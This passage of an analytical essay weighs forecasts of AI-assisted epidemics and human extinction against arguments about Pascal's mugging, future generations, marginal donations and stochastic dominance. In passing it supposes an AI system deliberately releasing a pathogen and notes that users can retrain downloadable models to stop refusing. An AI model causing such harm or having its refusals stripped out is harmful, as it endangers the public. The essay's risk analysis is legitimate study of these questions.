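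On a lognormal curve fitted to GovAI's baseline range, only one epidemic in 2,000 kills more than 100 million people, and these epidemics account for about 3% of expected deaths. The implied chance of such an epidemic is about one in 1.3 million a year at baseline, and about one in 200,000 a year if AI helps with laboratory work and planning.

For the scenario in which AI also helps to find new viruses, GovAI raises the top of its 90% range from 10 million deaths to 100 million, which means that one epidemic in 20 would kill more than 100 million people. With a 1.3% yearly chance of an epidemic, the chance of one that large is about one in 1,500 a year. The ends of these ranges are rough guesses, so the result is too uncertain to rely on heavily, but it suggests that AI could raise the chance of the very worst epidemics more than the chance of epidemics in general.

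### Mass death short of extinction

Even an epidemic that killed hundreds of millions would be a limited-casualty scenario. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that billions of deaths would not be extinction if anyone survived. People are widely scattered, some depend much less on modern infrastructure than others, and survivors might adapt even after their institutions collapsed. A forecast of mass death is therefore a poor guide to the chance of extinction.

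Most recent forecasts are about mass death. AI experts surveyed in May and June 2026 for the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) estimated how likely AI is to cause, by 2100, a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period. The median estimate was 2% if AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, and 10% if AI by then matches or surpasses the best humans at both cognitive and physical work.

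This question covers non-biological catastrophes too, such as those caused by AI-run weapons or by AI systems acting on their own. The Forecasting Research Institute also asked about smaller disasters, with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. Forecasters most often expected those to come from errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks, and mentioned deliberate human use of AI as a weapon less often.

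Suppose, for illustration, that a tenth of the risk of a catastrophe that kills at least 10% of humanity is biological. The chance of a biological catastrophe on that scale would then be 0.2% to 1% by 2100, or about 0.003% to 0.014% a year. It would kill at least 800 million people, so the expected toll is at least 20,000 to 110,000 deaths a year. Even without assuming extinction, this is more than the 12,000 deaths a year that GovAI attributes to AI.

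Samotsvety (2024), a group of forecasters, estimated the chance of events that might lead up to an existential catastrophe. They gave 2.2% for biological weapons, and individual forecasts ranged only from 2% to 2.5%. The event is reportedly an attack within the next ten years that kills over a million people in one year. That is about 0.2% a year, close to the survey medians described earlier, although those used a lower death toll and included accidents.

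### Forecasts of extinction

The 2022 tournament also produced forecasts of extinction, defined as the world's population falling below 5,000. Williams reports that the median superforecaster gave a 0.012% chance that pathogens would cause this by 2100, and the median biorisk expert gave 1.01%. Engineered pathogens account for most of each figure, at about 0.01% and 1%.

The hundredfold gap is hard to interpret. Only seven biorisk experts answered the final survey, and the organisers had recruited some of their experts through groups that work on existential risk. Williams thinks the experts are unlikely to be representative of the field. The superforecasters have a good record, but mostly on questions that resolve within a few years. No one can check the reasoning on either side, because the organisers didn't ask for written reasons on these questions for fear of spreading dangerous ideas.

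Oddly, the two groups gave similar answers about particular routes to disaster, such as laboratory leaks and biological weapons. Williams suggests that one or both groups may not have connected those answers to their overall estimates. Alternatively, the experts may have been thinking of a route that no question covered, such as an AI system deliberately releasing a pathogen.

Older estimates vary even more. In a 2008 survey by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, the figures for engineered and natural pathogens total about 2% by 2100. In 2020, the philosopher Toby Ord estimated about 3%, but for existential catastrophe, which includes a permanent collapse that some people survive. In 2021, the forecast on the website Metaculus was 0.17% for a population decline of more than 95%. Thorstad reports that Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie used three methods in 2017 and got results from 1.6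 in a million to 2% per century.

The table spreads each estimate evenly over its period and multiplies the yearly chance by the 8 billion people now alive.

| Source | Outcome | Estimate | Chance per year | Expected deaths per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008 | Extinction by 2100 | 2.05% | 1 in 4,400 | 1.8 million |
| Millett and Snyder-Beattie, 2017 | Extinction, per century | 0.00016% to 2% | 1 in 62 million to 1 in 5,000 | 130 to 1.6 million |
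| Ord, 2020 | Existential catastrophe by 2120 | 3.3% | 1 in 3,000 | Up to 2.7 million |
| Metaculus, 2021 | Decline of over 95% by 2100 | 0.17% | 1 in 46,000 | 170,000 |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction from engineered pathogens by 2100 | 0.01% | 1 in 780,000 | 10,000 |
| Biorisk experts, 2022 | Same | 1% | 1 in 7,800 | 1 million |

All of these estimates are at least four years old, and the tournament closed a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. They also cover biological risk from every source, so none of them shows how much risk AI adds. They are useful here mainly for showing the range that informed people have found believable. Over a single year, only the lower part of Millett and Snyder-Beattie's range falls below Lewis's threshold of one in a million, though the superforecasters' figure is just above it.

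### Counting only people alive now

The superforecasters' 0.01% probability of extinction is about 1.3 in a million a year, or roughly 10,000 expected deaths a year among people now alive. GovAI estimates that AI would add 12,000 expected deaths a year through limited-casualty epidemics. By these figures, extinction accounts for a little under half of the total.

This comparison overstates extinction's share of the harm from AI, because the superforecasters' 0.01% includes attacks and accidents that have nothing to do with AI. If AI accounted for a tenth of that risk, extinction would contribute 1,000 expected deaths a year. At the biorisk experts' 1%, extinction contributes a million expected deaths a year, about 99% of the total, and even a tenth of that is 100,000. The share of harm that comes from extinction therefore depends almost entirely on whether one believes the superforecasters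 or the seven biorisk experts.

But the case for taking precautions doesn't depend on which group is right. Even if an engineered disease could never kill everyone, and the chance of extinction is therefore zero, there are still 12,000 expected deaths a year. The experts' figure makes the case much stronger, and its probability, one in 7,800 a year, is hardly Pascalian. Neither argument needs to count people who don't yet exist. In a comment on Thorstad's paper, Ord similarly notes that some people think the risk to the living is large enough that there's no need to consider future generations.

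### Counting future generations

The philosopher Derek Parfit compared a war that kills 99% of humanity with a war that kills everyone. He thought the second would be many times worse, although it kills only slightly more people, because it also prevents every later life. Some philosophers disagree because they accept neutrality, the view that creating happy people has little or no value in itself. They would add little or nothing to the figures above for the loss of future lives.

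For those who side with Parfit, the total depends on how many people would otherwise have lived. If 10 billion people live in each century for a billion years, roughly how long the Earth may stay habitable, 10<sup>17</sup> people will live, or 12.5 million times the number alive today. The superforecasters' 0.01% then implies an expected loss of about 130 billion lives a year instead of 10,000, and GovAI's 12,000 deaths are negligible by comparison.

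If extinction would mean the loss of 10<sup>17</sup> lives, a yearly chance of about one in 8 trillion is enough to match GovAI's estimate of 12,000 deaths a year. Even a probability that nobody believes can therefore dominate the expected harm. For example, the curve that fits GovAI's range of death tolls has no upper limit, and it implies a chance of about one in 15 billion that an epidemic kills 8 billion people. Righetti fitted the range to ordinary epidemics, so the curve is not evidence about epidemics that large. But if someone took it seriously, AI's addition of 0.85 percentage points to the yearly chance of an epidemic would add about six in 10 trillion to the yearly chance of extinction. Multiplied by 10<sup>17</sup> lives, this is nearly 60,000 expected lives lost a year, about five times GovAI's estimate.

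So the argument relies on extinction only when someone counts future people in such numbers. It then also shifts from an event that may happen once in a few hundred years to one whose probability could be almost anything above zero without changing the conclusion.

### Why the future may be worth less

Thorstad accepts for the sake of argument that future people count as much as present ones, but he argues that there will probably be far fewer than 10<sup>17</sup> of them.

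One of his reasons is that later centuries bring dangers of their own. To have even a one-in-100-million chance of lasting a billion years, humanity would need a constant extinction risk below about two in a million per century. Many of the people most worried about extinction put this century's risk at 15% to 20%. If the risk stayed at 20%, the expected number of further centuries would be (1 − 0.2) ÷ 0.2, which is four. At 10 billion people per century, that is 40 billion future lives, compared with about a trillion if the risk stayed at 1% per century.

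A second paper by Thorstad, *High risk, low reward*, builds on this to show that if extinction risk is the same every century, the value of cutting this century's risk by a given fraction doesn't depend on how high the risk is. Let *r* be the risk of extinction in each century and *v* the value of a century of human life. Cutting this century's risk by a fraction *f*, while leaving later risks alone, raises the chance of surviving the century by *f* × *r*. Survival is worth *v* ÷ *r*, counting this century and the expected value of later ones. The gain is therefore *f* × *r* × *v* ÷ *r*, which equals *f* × *v*.

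Removing all of this century's risk is therefore worth one century of human life, whether the risk was 20% or 0.2%. When the risk is higher, a safeguard can remove more of it, but the expected future it protects is shorter. People who argue that humanity is in great danger may thus weaken their own case for astronomical stakes. Ord says he made broadly the same point in his book *The Precipice*.

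One century is still worth a lot. If biological extinction accounts for one percentage point of a 20% risk, eliminating that point is worth a twentieth of a century, or about 500 million lives. Thorstad's argument is a strong objection to figures like 10<sup>17</sup> but a much weaker one to spending on biosecurity, although how much weaker depends on what the spending can achieve.

Changing the model to favour large stakes raises the value of reducing risk by less than one might expect. If the value of each century grows linearly, so that the hundredth is worth 100 times the first, then cutting a 20% risk by a tenth this century is worth half as much as the present century, rather than a tenth. If all centuries are equally valuable but the action cuts the risk by a tenth in every one, it is worth five-ninths of a century.

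Thorstad's other main reason is that people are having fewer children. Estimates like 10<sup>17</sup> depend on the population staying near the largest number the planet can support, but most demographers expect the population to peak this century and then fall. In projections by Michael Geruso and Dean Spears, if the average settles at 1.66 births per woman, only 20 to 30 billion more people will ever be born, even if no catastrophe happens. Projections over many centuries are uncertain. For instance, groups with large families could come to make up more of the population, though Thorstad notes that birth rates are falling even among them.

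If the population does shrink like this, extinction also becomes less exceptional. Thorstad cites work by Gustav Alexandrie and Maya Eden suggesting that medium-sized disasters such as wars and famines could reduce the number of future people by a tenth or a hundredth as much as extinction would. An epidemic with limited casualties might have a similar effect.

The next table shows how the expected loss from extinction varies with the size of the future. The first row covers only people alive now, and the others cover only future people.

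| People who count | Assumption | Lives lost per year at 0.01% by 2100 | At 1% by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | Only people alive now | 10,000 | 1 million |
| 30 billion | Birth rates stay low | 40,000 | 4 million |
| 40 billion | 20% extinction risk per century | 50,000 | 5 million |
| 1 trillion | 1% extinction risk per century | 1.3 million | 130 million |
| 10<sup>14</sup> | Greaves and MacAskill's cautious estimate | 130 million | 13 billion |
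| 10<sup>17</sup> | 10 billion people per century for a billion years | 130 billion | 13 trillion |

If birth rates are low or the background risk is high, counting future generations multiplies the loss from extinction by four or five rather than ten million. At the superforecasters' probability, the expected loss from extinction is only three or four times the 12,000 deaths a year that GovAI expects AI to add through limited-casualty epidemics.

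### A small chance of a vast future

The best way to defend the larger estimates is to suppose that the danger is temporary. The astronomer Carl Sagan called the present a "time of perils" that a civilisation might pass through on its way to lasting safety. *High risk, low reward* uses the example of a person with a 20% chance of dying each day to show why the danger must be short. It makes sense for the person to put great effort into surviving if the danger lasts only a weekend and a long life follows, but if it lasts a year, they will almost certainly die whatever they do, and would do better to enjoy the time they have.

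By Thorstad's figures, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 160 centuries of human life if the period of high risk lasts two centuries and the risk then falls from 20% to 0.01% per century. If the period lasts 50 centuries, the same cut is worth a tenth of a century. The cut is therefore worth a great deal only if the period of high risk is short and the centuries after it are extremely safe.

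Thorstad doubts that we have good reason to expect a safe future. He finds the argument that humanity will become wiser lacking in detail. Leopold Aschenbrenner argues that richer societies will spend more on safety because they have more to lose and gain less from extra consumption. Thorstad replies that Aschenbrenner's economic model treats consumption as the cause of the danger, whereas the risk of bioterrorism grows with technology. He leaves aside the possibility that advanced AI will end the danger, for example by putting civilisation under the control of a single entity that can manage the risks. This is a significant omission, since many people who expect a safe future expect AI to bring it about.

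Ord replies to Thorstad that Bostrom's estimate needs only a small chance, perhaps one in a million, that the risk of extinction eventually falls to about one in a billion a year. A safeguard adopted today only has to keep humanity going until then, and doesn't have to cause the fall itself. Ord notes that the nautilus has been around for 500 million years, so species can be that safe. If humanity has even a one-in-400 chance of lasting as long, that possibility alone adds over a million years to the expected length of its future.

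The arithmetic is correct, and assuming a larger future makes the result more extreme. Greaves and MacAskill put the number of future lives at 10<sup>36</sup> if humanity settles the Milky Way. Someone who gives this only a one-in-a-trillion chance should still expect 10<sup>24</sup> future people, ten million times the 10<sup>17</sup> that Thorstad's arguments were meant to reduce. With numbers this large, dividing the probability by a thousand or a million makes no practical difference.

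This also makes the reply fanatical. A defender accepts that a vast future is very unlikely but still lets the size of that future decide the matter. If a critic lowers the probability by a factor of a thousand, the defender can propose a future ten thousand times larger. In Bostrom's "Pascal's Mugging", Pascal loses his wallet in the same way, by holding the probability fixed while the mugger raises the prize. The critic can object that the probability of a future may fall faster than its size grows, in which case the largest futures add little. The defender can answer that we can't be certain of this, and that even a slight chance of being wrong brings back the enormous numbers, but this answer repeats the same reasoning with a still smaller probability.

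The probabilities also multiply. A safeguard can save the vast future only if an engineered pathogen is on course to end humanity and humanity is otherwise heading for lasting safety. Using the superforecasters' 0.01% for the first and Ord's one in a million for the second, the chance of both is one in ten billion over the rest of the century. Even Lewis finds a probability that small reasonably Pascalian. The chance that a particular safeguard saves that future is lower still, because the safeguard might not work.

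Ord grants that there may be "Pascallian concerns", since much of the expected value comes from the extreme end of the distribution. He suggests that Thorstad's critics and allies might do better to debate whether expected value is the right measure in such cases. Thorstad also raises the worry in a footnote to *High risk, low reward*, where he says that appealing to a tiny chance of infinite value would make the problem of fanaticism worse.

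But not everyone who believes in a vast future is making the fanatical argument. Ord thought Bostrom needed a probability of at least one in a million, and his own estimate is much higher. Even with the superforecasters' figure for extinction, someone who thinks there is a 10% chance that humanity will soon become safe for a very long time gets a combined probability of one in 100,000 over the century, which is ten times Lewis's threshold. To dismiss this person's argument, Thorstad would have to show that 10% is far too high, and the evidence on that is mostly the arguments about wisdom, wealth and AI that he finds unconvincing or leaves aside.

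## The probability that one decision makes the difference

A one-in-100,000 chance that an engineered pathogen deprives humanity of a long and safe future is the probability of an event. The probability that a decision by a particular government, company or person determines whether that event happens is lower, sometimes enormously so.

A thought experiment shows why the gap matters. At the end of time, God will flip a coin. If it lands heads, everyone goes to heaven, and if tails, everyone goes to hell. A stranger offers to make it land heads in exchange for your wallet. You think he is almost certainly lying, but he points out that so many people are affected that paying has the higher expected value. You object that this is Pascal's mugging. He replies that it can't be, because the chance of everyone going to hell is 50%.

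Nobody would hand over a wallet on hearing this. The wallet, like the pint in Balfour's story, would make only a minute change in the outcome. One response to the thought experiment was that it attacks a straw man, since most critics of AI safety donations already doubt that a donation would affect the outcome. If so, defenders who quote the size of the risk, as Brennan does, aren't answering those critics.

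A more serious objection is that the stranger can only help or do nothing, whereas real interventions can also cause harm. People who work on AI safety disagree about which of the field's respected projects have made things worse. In biology, a safeguard that blocks legitimate researchers might delay a vaccine, and a public warning might give someone the idea for an attack. The chance of causing harm therefore has to be subtracted from the chance of preventing it. If a policy has a 1 in 1,000 chance of preventing an epidemic and a 1 in 1,500 chance of causing one, it reduces the chance of an epidemic by 1 in 3,000. With a probability as small as the mugger's, nobody can tell whether the net effect is positive.

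The thought experiment doesn't imply that working on AI risk is a case of Pascal's mugging. Almost anyone is within about four acquaintances of a president or the head of an AI company, but this gives less reason for optimism than it seems to. If each person in the chain has a 1% chance of swaying the next, a message has a one in 100 million chance of getting through four links.

### Three levels of decision

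The size of the gap between the two probabilities depends on who is deciding. The following figures are illustrative, and they all concern the safeguard from the earlier example, which would remove a tenth of the AI increment if every large developer adopted it. They assume that:

- AI is as capable as in GovAI's scenario, so the yearly chance of an epidemic is 1.0%, of which AI adds 0.85 percentage points
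- these chances stay the same for ten years
- an epidemic kills 2.5 million people on average
- the safeguard has no harmful side effects.

Suppose first that a government can impose the safeguard on every large developer, and that none of them would adopt it otherwise. The safeguard then lowers the yearly chance of an epidemic by 0.085 percentage points, the 1 in 1,200 given earlier. Over ten years, the chance of at least one epidemic falls from 9.6% to 8.8%, a difference of about 1 in 130. In practice, no single government controls every developer, and a rule that covered half of the relevant use would reduce the risk by half as much.

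A company acting alone reduces the risk by less. Suppose a quarter of the people whom the safeguard would stop rely on this company's models, and four-fifths of those it turns away find equally good help elsewhere. The reduction is then 0.085 × 1/4 × 1/5, or 0.00425 percentage points, about 1 in 24,000 a year.

The four-fifths is a guess, and it depends largely on freely downloadable models. Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how a model behaves. Anyone with suitable computers can then run the model privately. The developer can't filter questions, ban users or take the model back, and users can retrain it to stop refusing. Anthropic has already seen the operators of the covert platform it banned make a similar substitution.

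A company's safeguard can prevent only those attacks that need more help than the best downloadable model gives. If downloadable models match today's protected model in a year, the safeguard on today's model works for only a year. The company can also protect its next model, but that would block only the extra help the new model provides. The company's chance of preventing an epidemic would be about 1 in 4,700 a year with no substitution and zero with complete substitution, even though the event probability would still be 1%.

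Downloadable models also limit what a government can do. The experts surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute expected safeguards to remove about nine-tenths of the added risk, but those safeguards included keeping the most capable models proprietary. A rule without that provision would presumably reduce the risk less.

One company's choice might matter more as an example to others than through its direct effect. If it had a 10% chance of leading the whole industry to adopt the safeguard, that influence alone would have a 1 in 12,000 chance per year of preventing an epidemic, twice the chance from the direct effect.

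The analyst in the earlier illustration raises the chance that developers adopt the safeguard by 0.1 percentage points. Suppose that a $10 million campaign raises the chance of adoption by five points, and that a donor's $10,000 gift accounts for a thousandth of that effect, or 0.005 points.

| Decision | Chance of preventing an epidemic, per year | Over ten years | Expected deaths prevented per year |
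|---|---|---|---|
| Government rule for all large developers | 1 in 1,200 | 1 in 130 | 2,100 |
| One company's safeguard | 1 in 24,000 | 1 in 2,600 | 110 |
| One analyst's work | 1 in 1.2 million | 1 in 130,000 | 2 |
| One $10,000 donation | 1 in 24 million | 1 in 2.6 million | 0.1 |

The event probability is the same in every row, but the government's chance of making the difference is 20,000 times the donor's. By Lewis's threshold of one in a million, the government and the company clearly face ordinary probabilities. The analyst's chance is just below the threshold over one year and well above it over ten, and the donor's is below it over both periods.

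That doesn't mean the donor needs a rule about tiny probabilities. Her gift prevents about one expected death over ten years. *Tiny probabilities and the value of the far future* (Kosonen 2023) assumes that the same $10,000 would save about 2.5 lives if given to the Against Malaria Foundation, which distributes bednets. On these assumptions, even a strict expected-value maximiser would buy bednets. If the safeguard removed nine-tenths of the increment instead of one-tenth, the campaign would save nearly ten expected lives, more than the bednets would. As long as the stakes are a few million deaths, either option could have the higher expected value, depending on how effective the safeguard and the campaign are.

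### What a dollar buys against extinction

With extinction, the probabilities are much smaller and the stakes much larger. Tarsney has estimated what a dollar of biosecurity spending achieves, using figures that are meant to be conservative:

- The risk of human extinction by 2100 is 1%, the superforecasters' median in the 2022 tournament.
- Biotechnology accounts for a tenth of that, or 0.1%.
- Spending $250 billion cuts the biotechnology risk by 1% of its level, or 0.001 percentage points. This estimate comes from Millett and Snyder-Beattie.
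- Each dollar achieves as much as the last.

The programme therefore has a 1 in 100,000 chance of preventing extinction. Dividing that by its $250 billion cost gives a chance of 4 × 10<sup>-17</sup> per dollar, or 1 in 25 quadrillion. If extinction would prevent 10<sup>17</sup> future lives, each dollar saves four lives in expectation. The best public health charities need about $3,500 to save one life.

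One of these inputs is less conservative than it looks. The superforecasters who gave 1% for extinction from all causes gave only about 0.01% for engineered pathogens, which is a hundredth of the total, not the tenth assumed above. Using their figure reduces the result to 4 × 10<sup>-18</sup> per dollar, or 0.4 lives. That is still far better than any health charity, but only because the future is assumed to be so large. Even on Tarsney's original figures, a donor does better with public health unless extinction would mean the loss of more than about 7 trillion lives, and several of the estimates in the previous section are below that.

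The dollar's chance of preventing extinction looks Pascalian because it is smaller than the one in 10 quadrillion that Bostrom's Pascal gave his mugger. But in Tarsney's calculation, extinction caused by biotechnology has a probability of 1 in 1,000.

But the probability per dollar is tiny partly because a dollar is a small amount of money. Monton's threshold for ignoring a probability is 1 in 2 quadrillion, so on Tarsney's figures he could ignore the effect of a $12 gift but not a $13 one. Yudkowsky has made a similar point about work on AI risk. In any large effort that either succeeds or fails, each unit of work adds only a small chance of success, and he thinks the comparison with Pascal's wager is fair only if the effort as a whole is very unlikely to succeed.

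That test separates the two scenarios fairly well. The government rule in the table has a 1 in 1,200 chance of preventing an epidemic each year, which is not small by Pascalian standards. The $250 billion programme has a 1 in 100,000 chance of preventing extinction over the rest of the century. Using the superforecasters' figure for engineered pathogens lowers that chance to 1 in a million, which is exactly Lewis's threshold.

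### Adding up small contributions

People usually defend small contributions by comparing them to voting. Suppose that one vote has a one-in-ten-million chance of deciding an election, and that electing the better candidate would give each of 100 million people a benefit worth $100. The expected benefit of voting for that candidate is $1,000, easily enough to justify an hour's trouble. Someone who ignores such small chances would stay at home, and if all the candidate's supporters did the same, the candidate would lose.

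*Tiny Probabilities of Vast Utilities*, a series of essays on the same problem, extends the comparison. It argues that it is hard to find a view that undermines the case for mainstream work on the long-term future without also undermining the case for voting, wearing a seatbelt or building safer nuclear reactors.

Voting is an imperfect comparison for biosecurity donations because a vote does some good even when it doesn't decide the election. It changes the margin of victory and helps keep up the habit of voting. Cancer research, another popular comparison, produces new treatments that people can count. A biosecurity donor may never find out whether there would have been an epidemic, so she has a harder time checking whether the contributions together achieve anything.

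Kosonen develops the strongest version of the argument. She imagines that an asteroid will almost certainly hit the Earth, and that each of many defence systems has a tiny chance of stopping it. Research teams looking for a vaccine against a new virus could be in the same position. Suppose 10,000 teams each have an independent 1 in 2,000 chance of success, at a small cost. If they all try, the chance that at least one succeeds is over 99%. But if each team ignores probabilities below 1 in 1,000, none of them tries and the virus spreads, even though every team has followed the rule.

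She concludes that people who discount small probabilities must either consider everyone's efforts together or consider each person's efforts alone. If they ask whether the combined efforts have a non-negligible chance of success, discounting gives them no reason to dismiss work to prevent extinction. If they consider each person's efforts alone, their rule leads to disasters like this one, which counts against it.

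Considering the group doesn't strengthen the case for paying the mugger. If a million people each hand him a wallet, the chance that anyone gets the promised reward is no higher than if one person does, because he either has magic powers or doesn't. Kosonen makes the same observation. The donors to a biosecurity campaign are somewhere between the mugger's victims and the vaccine teams. Each gift makes the rule more likely to pass, but all of the gifts depend on the same rule. However many people give, their combined chance of making the difference can't exceed the rule's, which is 1 in 1,200 a year.

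It is less clear why an individual should care about the group's chances. A commenter on *Summary tiny probabilities and the value of the far future*, a post about the paper, objects that someone who judges acts by their consequences should compare the options she has, and that these don't include what everyone could do together, because she can't control the others.

Nefsky, a philosopher who studies collective harm, distinguishes two ways to answer people who say their own act makes no difference. One is to argue that it does, or at least might. The expected-value defence of voting does this, but anyone who ignores small probabilities can't use it. The other is to accept that the act makes no difference and find another reason to do it. For example, a person might help bring about a result without being decisive, so long as the result is still in doubt and depends partly on how many people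 act. Kosonen also considers following whichever rule would have the best results if people generally accepted it, and treating one's own choice as evidence of what similar people will choose.

All of these approaches need a rule for who belongs to the group. If it includes only this year's donors, they and next year's donors may still fail together. If it includes everyone who ever faces a small probability, there may be almost nothing left to discount.

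None of this matters much for a government, which can choose the entire $250 billion programme and evaluate it with an ordinary comparison of costs and benefits. On Tarsney's figures, a 1 in 100,000 chance of saving the 8 billion people now alive is worth 80,000 expected lives, at about $3.1 million each. That is below the US price of $8.75 million per death, even without counting future people or any smaller epidemics that the spending prevents. With the superforecasters' estimate for engineered pathogens, the cost rises to $31 million per life, and the programme fails the same test unless those other benefits make up the difference.

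People seem to judge groups and individuals differently. *Does One Person Make a Difference?* reports that people might think cleaner air justifies the inconvenience when 10,000 people walk to work instead of driving, but not when one person does. Both the benefit and the inconvenience grow with the number of walkers, so the balance between them should stay about the same. The finding suggests that we can't rely on the feeling that one contribution is pointless, though the mistake could equally be in how people judge the group.

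We can also add up the chances across decisions instead of people. Zhao argues in *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value* that if we consider the larger series each decision belongs to, all but the most risk-averse people would want us to choose the option with the highest expected value every time. This argument applies well to a legislature, which can pass many rules against unrelated dangers, but less well to the donor. If she gave $10,000 every year for 40 years, and each gift had the ten-year chance shown in the table, her total chance of preventing an epidemic would be only about 1 in 65,000.

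### Uncertainty about the rest of the world

Tarsney's *Exceeding Expectations* (2018) gives a reply that relies only on stochastic dominance, not on groups. Stochastic dominance is the principle, discussed earlier, that compares options by their chances of reaching each level of value. Nearly every decision theory satisfies it, including bounded utility and the usual form of tail discounting.

The principle alone settles very few choices. Suppose a treatment has a 50% chance of saving two lives and a 50% chance of causing one death. Neither treating nor doing nothing dominates, because treating is more likely to save two lives and doing nothing is more likely to avoid a death.

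But someone who cares about the total value in the world is also deeply unsure what that total is, because she doesn't know how many people and animals have lived, or how well. Tarsney calls this background uncertainty. For any given total, we can ask which option is more likely to reach it. The treatment makes the difference for the better if it works and the world would otherwise have fallen short by up to two lives. It makes the difference for the worse if it fails and the world would otherwise have reached the total with less than one life to spare. The first range is twice as wide as the second, so the treatment gives a better chance of reaching the total unless the background total is much more likely to be in the narrower range. If the treatment gives a better chance for every total, it dominates.

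Tarsney uses an example to make it seem less odd that distant lives should affect a medical decision. Methuselah, the only conscious being who will ever exist, can have 100 happy years for certain or a 10% chance of 1,500. Either choice seems reasonable. Now suppose a magic box will afterwards add a random number of happy or unhappy years to his life, typically in the thousands or tens of thousands. The safe option no longer guarantees him 100 happy years, because the box may add enough unhappy years to cancel them out. Whatever total he hopes for, the gamble now gives him a better chance of reaching it.

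The general result compares two options by their direct payoffs, ignoring the background. At each payoff level, the options may differ in their probability of doing at least that well. Let *G* be the sum of these differences over the levels where the first option's probability is higher, and *L* the sum over the levels where it is lower. *G* − *L* is the difference in expected value. Let *r* be the largest ratio between the background probability densities at any two totals that differ by no more than the gap between the best and worst direct payoffs. If *G* ÷ *L* is greater than *r*, the first option dominates. For the treatment, *G* is 1 and *L* is 0.5, so it dominates if *r* is below 2. As the background becomes more spread out, *r* falls towards 1, and eventually any option with a higher expected value dominates.

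Several conditions have to hold. The background must be independent of the choice and its direct results, and its value must add to theirs. The probability of very high and very low totals must not fall too quickly as the totals become more extreme. An exponential decline is slow enough, but a bell curve declines too fast. Tarsney argues that this condition is easy to meet, because anyone who gives a little credence to a slower decline ends up with a slower decline overall. The background must also be widely spread compared with what is at stake.

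Limited-casualty epidemics meet this last condition comfortably. Tarsney suggests, as a conservative figure, that half of the background probability lies within a span of about a billion lives. If the rest falls off exponentially, *r* is about 1.0035 for an epidemic that would kill 2.5 million people. A chance of preventing it, however small, therefore dominates saving a few lives for certain once it saves about 0.4% more lives in expectation. For an epidemic that would kill 100 million, the margin is about 15%. So even if the $10,000 donor uses an anti-fanatical rule that respects dominance, she should roughly maximize expected value, which on the assumptions in the table means buying bednets.

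This argument doesn't apply to Barrett's preferred rule, because background uncertainty doesn't change the difference that a choice makes. But someone who uses the rule will still reject a cheap safeguard with a 0.005% chance of preventing an epidemic, even when the safeguard dominates doing nothing. A defender of the rule has to say that it can be right to choose an option that is less likely than the alternative to reach any given level of value.

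Others can reject the conditions. A health minister who counts only deaths in her own country during her term has much less background uncertainty, perhaps too little for the result to apply. Someone who is unsure how much different kinds of minds matter may be unsure about the background and the stakes for the same reason, in which case the two aren't independent. Tarsney also admits to having little to say about the case where the universe is infinite.

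The result also stops applying when the stakes are very large compared with the background and the probability is very small. Tarsney illustrates this with a much narrower background, in which 95% of the probability lies within 500 lives of the middle. An option has a 50% chance of causing one death and a smaller chance of saving two lives. It has a higher expected value than doing nothing if the chance of saving two lives is above 25%, and it dominates if that chance is above about 25.2%. If the option could instead save 2,000 lives, it has a higher expected value when the chance of saving them is above 0.025%, but it doesn't dominate until that chance reaches about 0.3%, which is twelve times as high.

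A second theorem shows that there is always a probability below which a long shot does not dominate, however large the prize. When the alternative is saving one life for certain, this threshold is roughly one divided by the spread of the background, so if the spread is a billion lives, the threshold is one in a billion. Public health spending could save a life for $3,500. At 4 × 10<sup>-17</sup> per dollar, the same money buys a 1.4 × 10<sup>-13</sup> chance of preventing extinction, which is about 7,000 times smaller than the threshold.

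In later work, Tarsney argues that the spread is far wider once animals count, which lowers the threshold. Tarsney also allows that humanity might survive without ever achieving a vast future, which lowers the donation's chance of success by up to a factor of 100. The conservative estimate of that chance then falls below the threshold, and a more optimistic one falls above it. For the conservative estimate to reach the threshold, the spread would have to be about 700 trillion lives. Tarsney thinks a careful analysis would probably favour the donation.

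Some precautions fall well short of any such threshold. Tarsney points out that at any moment you might be carrying, without symptoms, a new pathogen that could end humanity. If the future is valuable enough, maximising expected value could require you to give up restaurants and concerts for good and wear full protective equipment to work. The chance that this saves humanity is so small compared with what you would give up that dominance almost certainly doesn't require it, so someone can accept the argument for funding biosecurity without taking these precautions.

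## How regulators and engineers treat risks of this size

Airline pilots regularly practise for engine failures that most of them will never see, and this is part of the job. Wearing protective equipment to work in case one is carrying a new pathogen would also guard against an unlikely event, but hardly anyone does it, and it seems absurd. In *Most small probabilities aren't Pascalian*, Lewis bases his threshold of one in a million on cases like the pilots', which nobody would call a Pascal's mugging.

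### Engines, buildings and asteroids

Lewis puts the rate of jet engine failure at about one per 400,000 flight hours, and the chance of a failure on a typical flight at between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000. The first figure fits a two-hour flight on two engines, and the second fits a flight of about ten hours on four. Very few failures cause a fatal crash, and Lewis considers one in a million flights a comfortable upper bound for such crashes. Airlines still fly with more engines than they need, and pilots decide before each take-off what they will do if one fails. Each measure prevents very few crashes, since a pilot who skipped this planning would probably manage anyway.

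Lewis could find no fatal examples after the 1990s, but there has been at least one. In 2015, a TransAsia turboprop lost power in one engine just after leaving Taipei, the crew shut down the other engine by mistake, and 43 people died. One more crash among tens of millions of flights a year doesn't push the rate above his upper bound.

Official standards address probabilities well below his threshold. American and European regulators expect any failure that would destroy an airliner to have a probability of no more than about one in a billion per flight hour.

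For buildings, Lewis suggests at most one collapse per million structure-years. The European design code aims for a yearly failure probability of about 1.3 in a million for ordinary buildings, and about one in ten million where a collapse would be especially serious. These are design targets rather than observed collapse rates, but they are close to his figure.

His third example is asteroid defence. He estimates the chance of a "planet killer" at between one in a million and one in ten million per century, which is at most one in 100 million a year. But US law directs NASA to search for asteroids as small as 140 metres across, which hit the Earth roughly once every 20,000 years and could devastate a region. Someone who gave no weight to human extinction could still support that search, so the example helps his argument less than it seems to.

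Lewis also estimates the risk in his example of crossing a road without looking. He assumes that the UK has 2,000 road-crossing injuries a year among 70 million people who each cross one road a day, and that not looking makes an injury 100 times more likely. The risk of injury is then about 8 in a million for each careless crossing, but about one in five over a lifetime of them. Regulators avoid this ambiguity about which period to measure by fixing the unit in advance, such as a flight hour or a year of a reactor's operation. The choice of unit is partly a convention, but fixing it stops people from picking whichever one suits their conclusion.

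### One person's risk and everyone's

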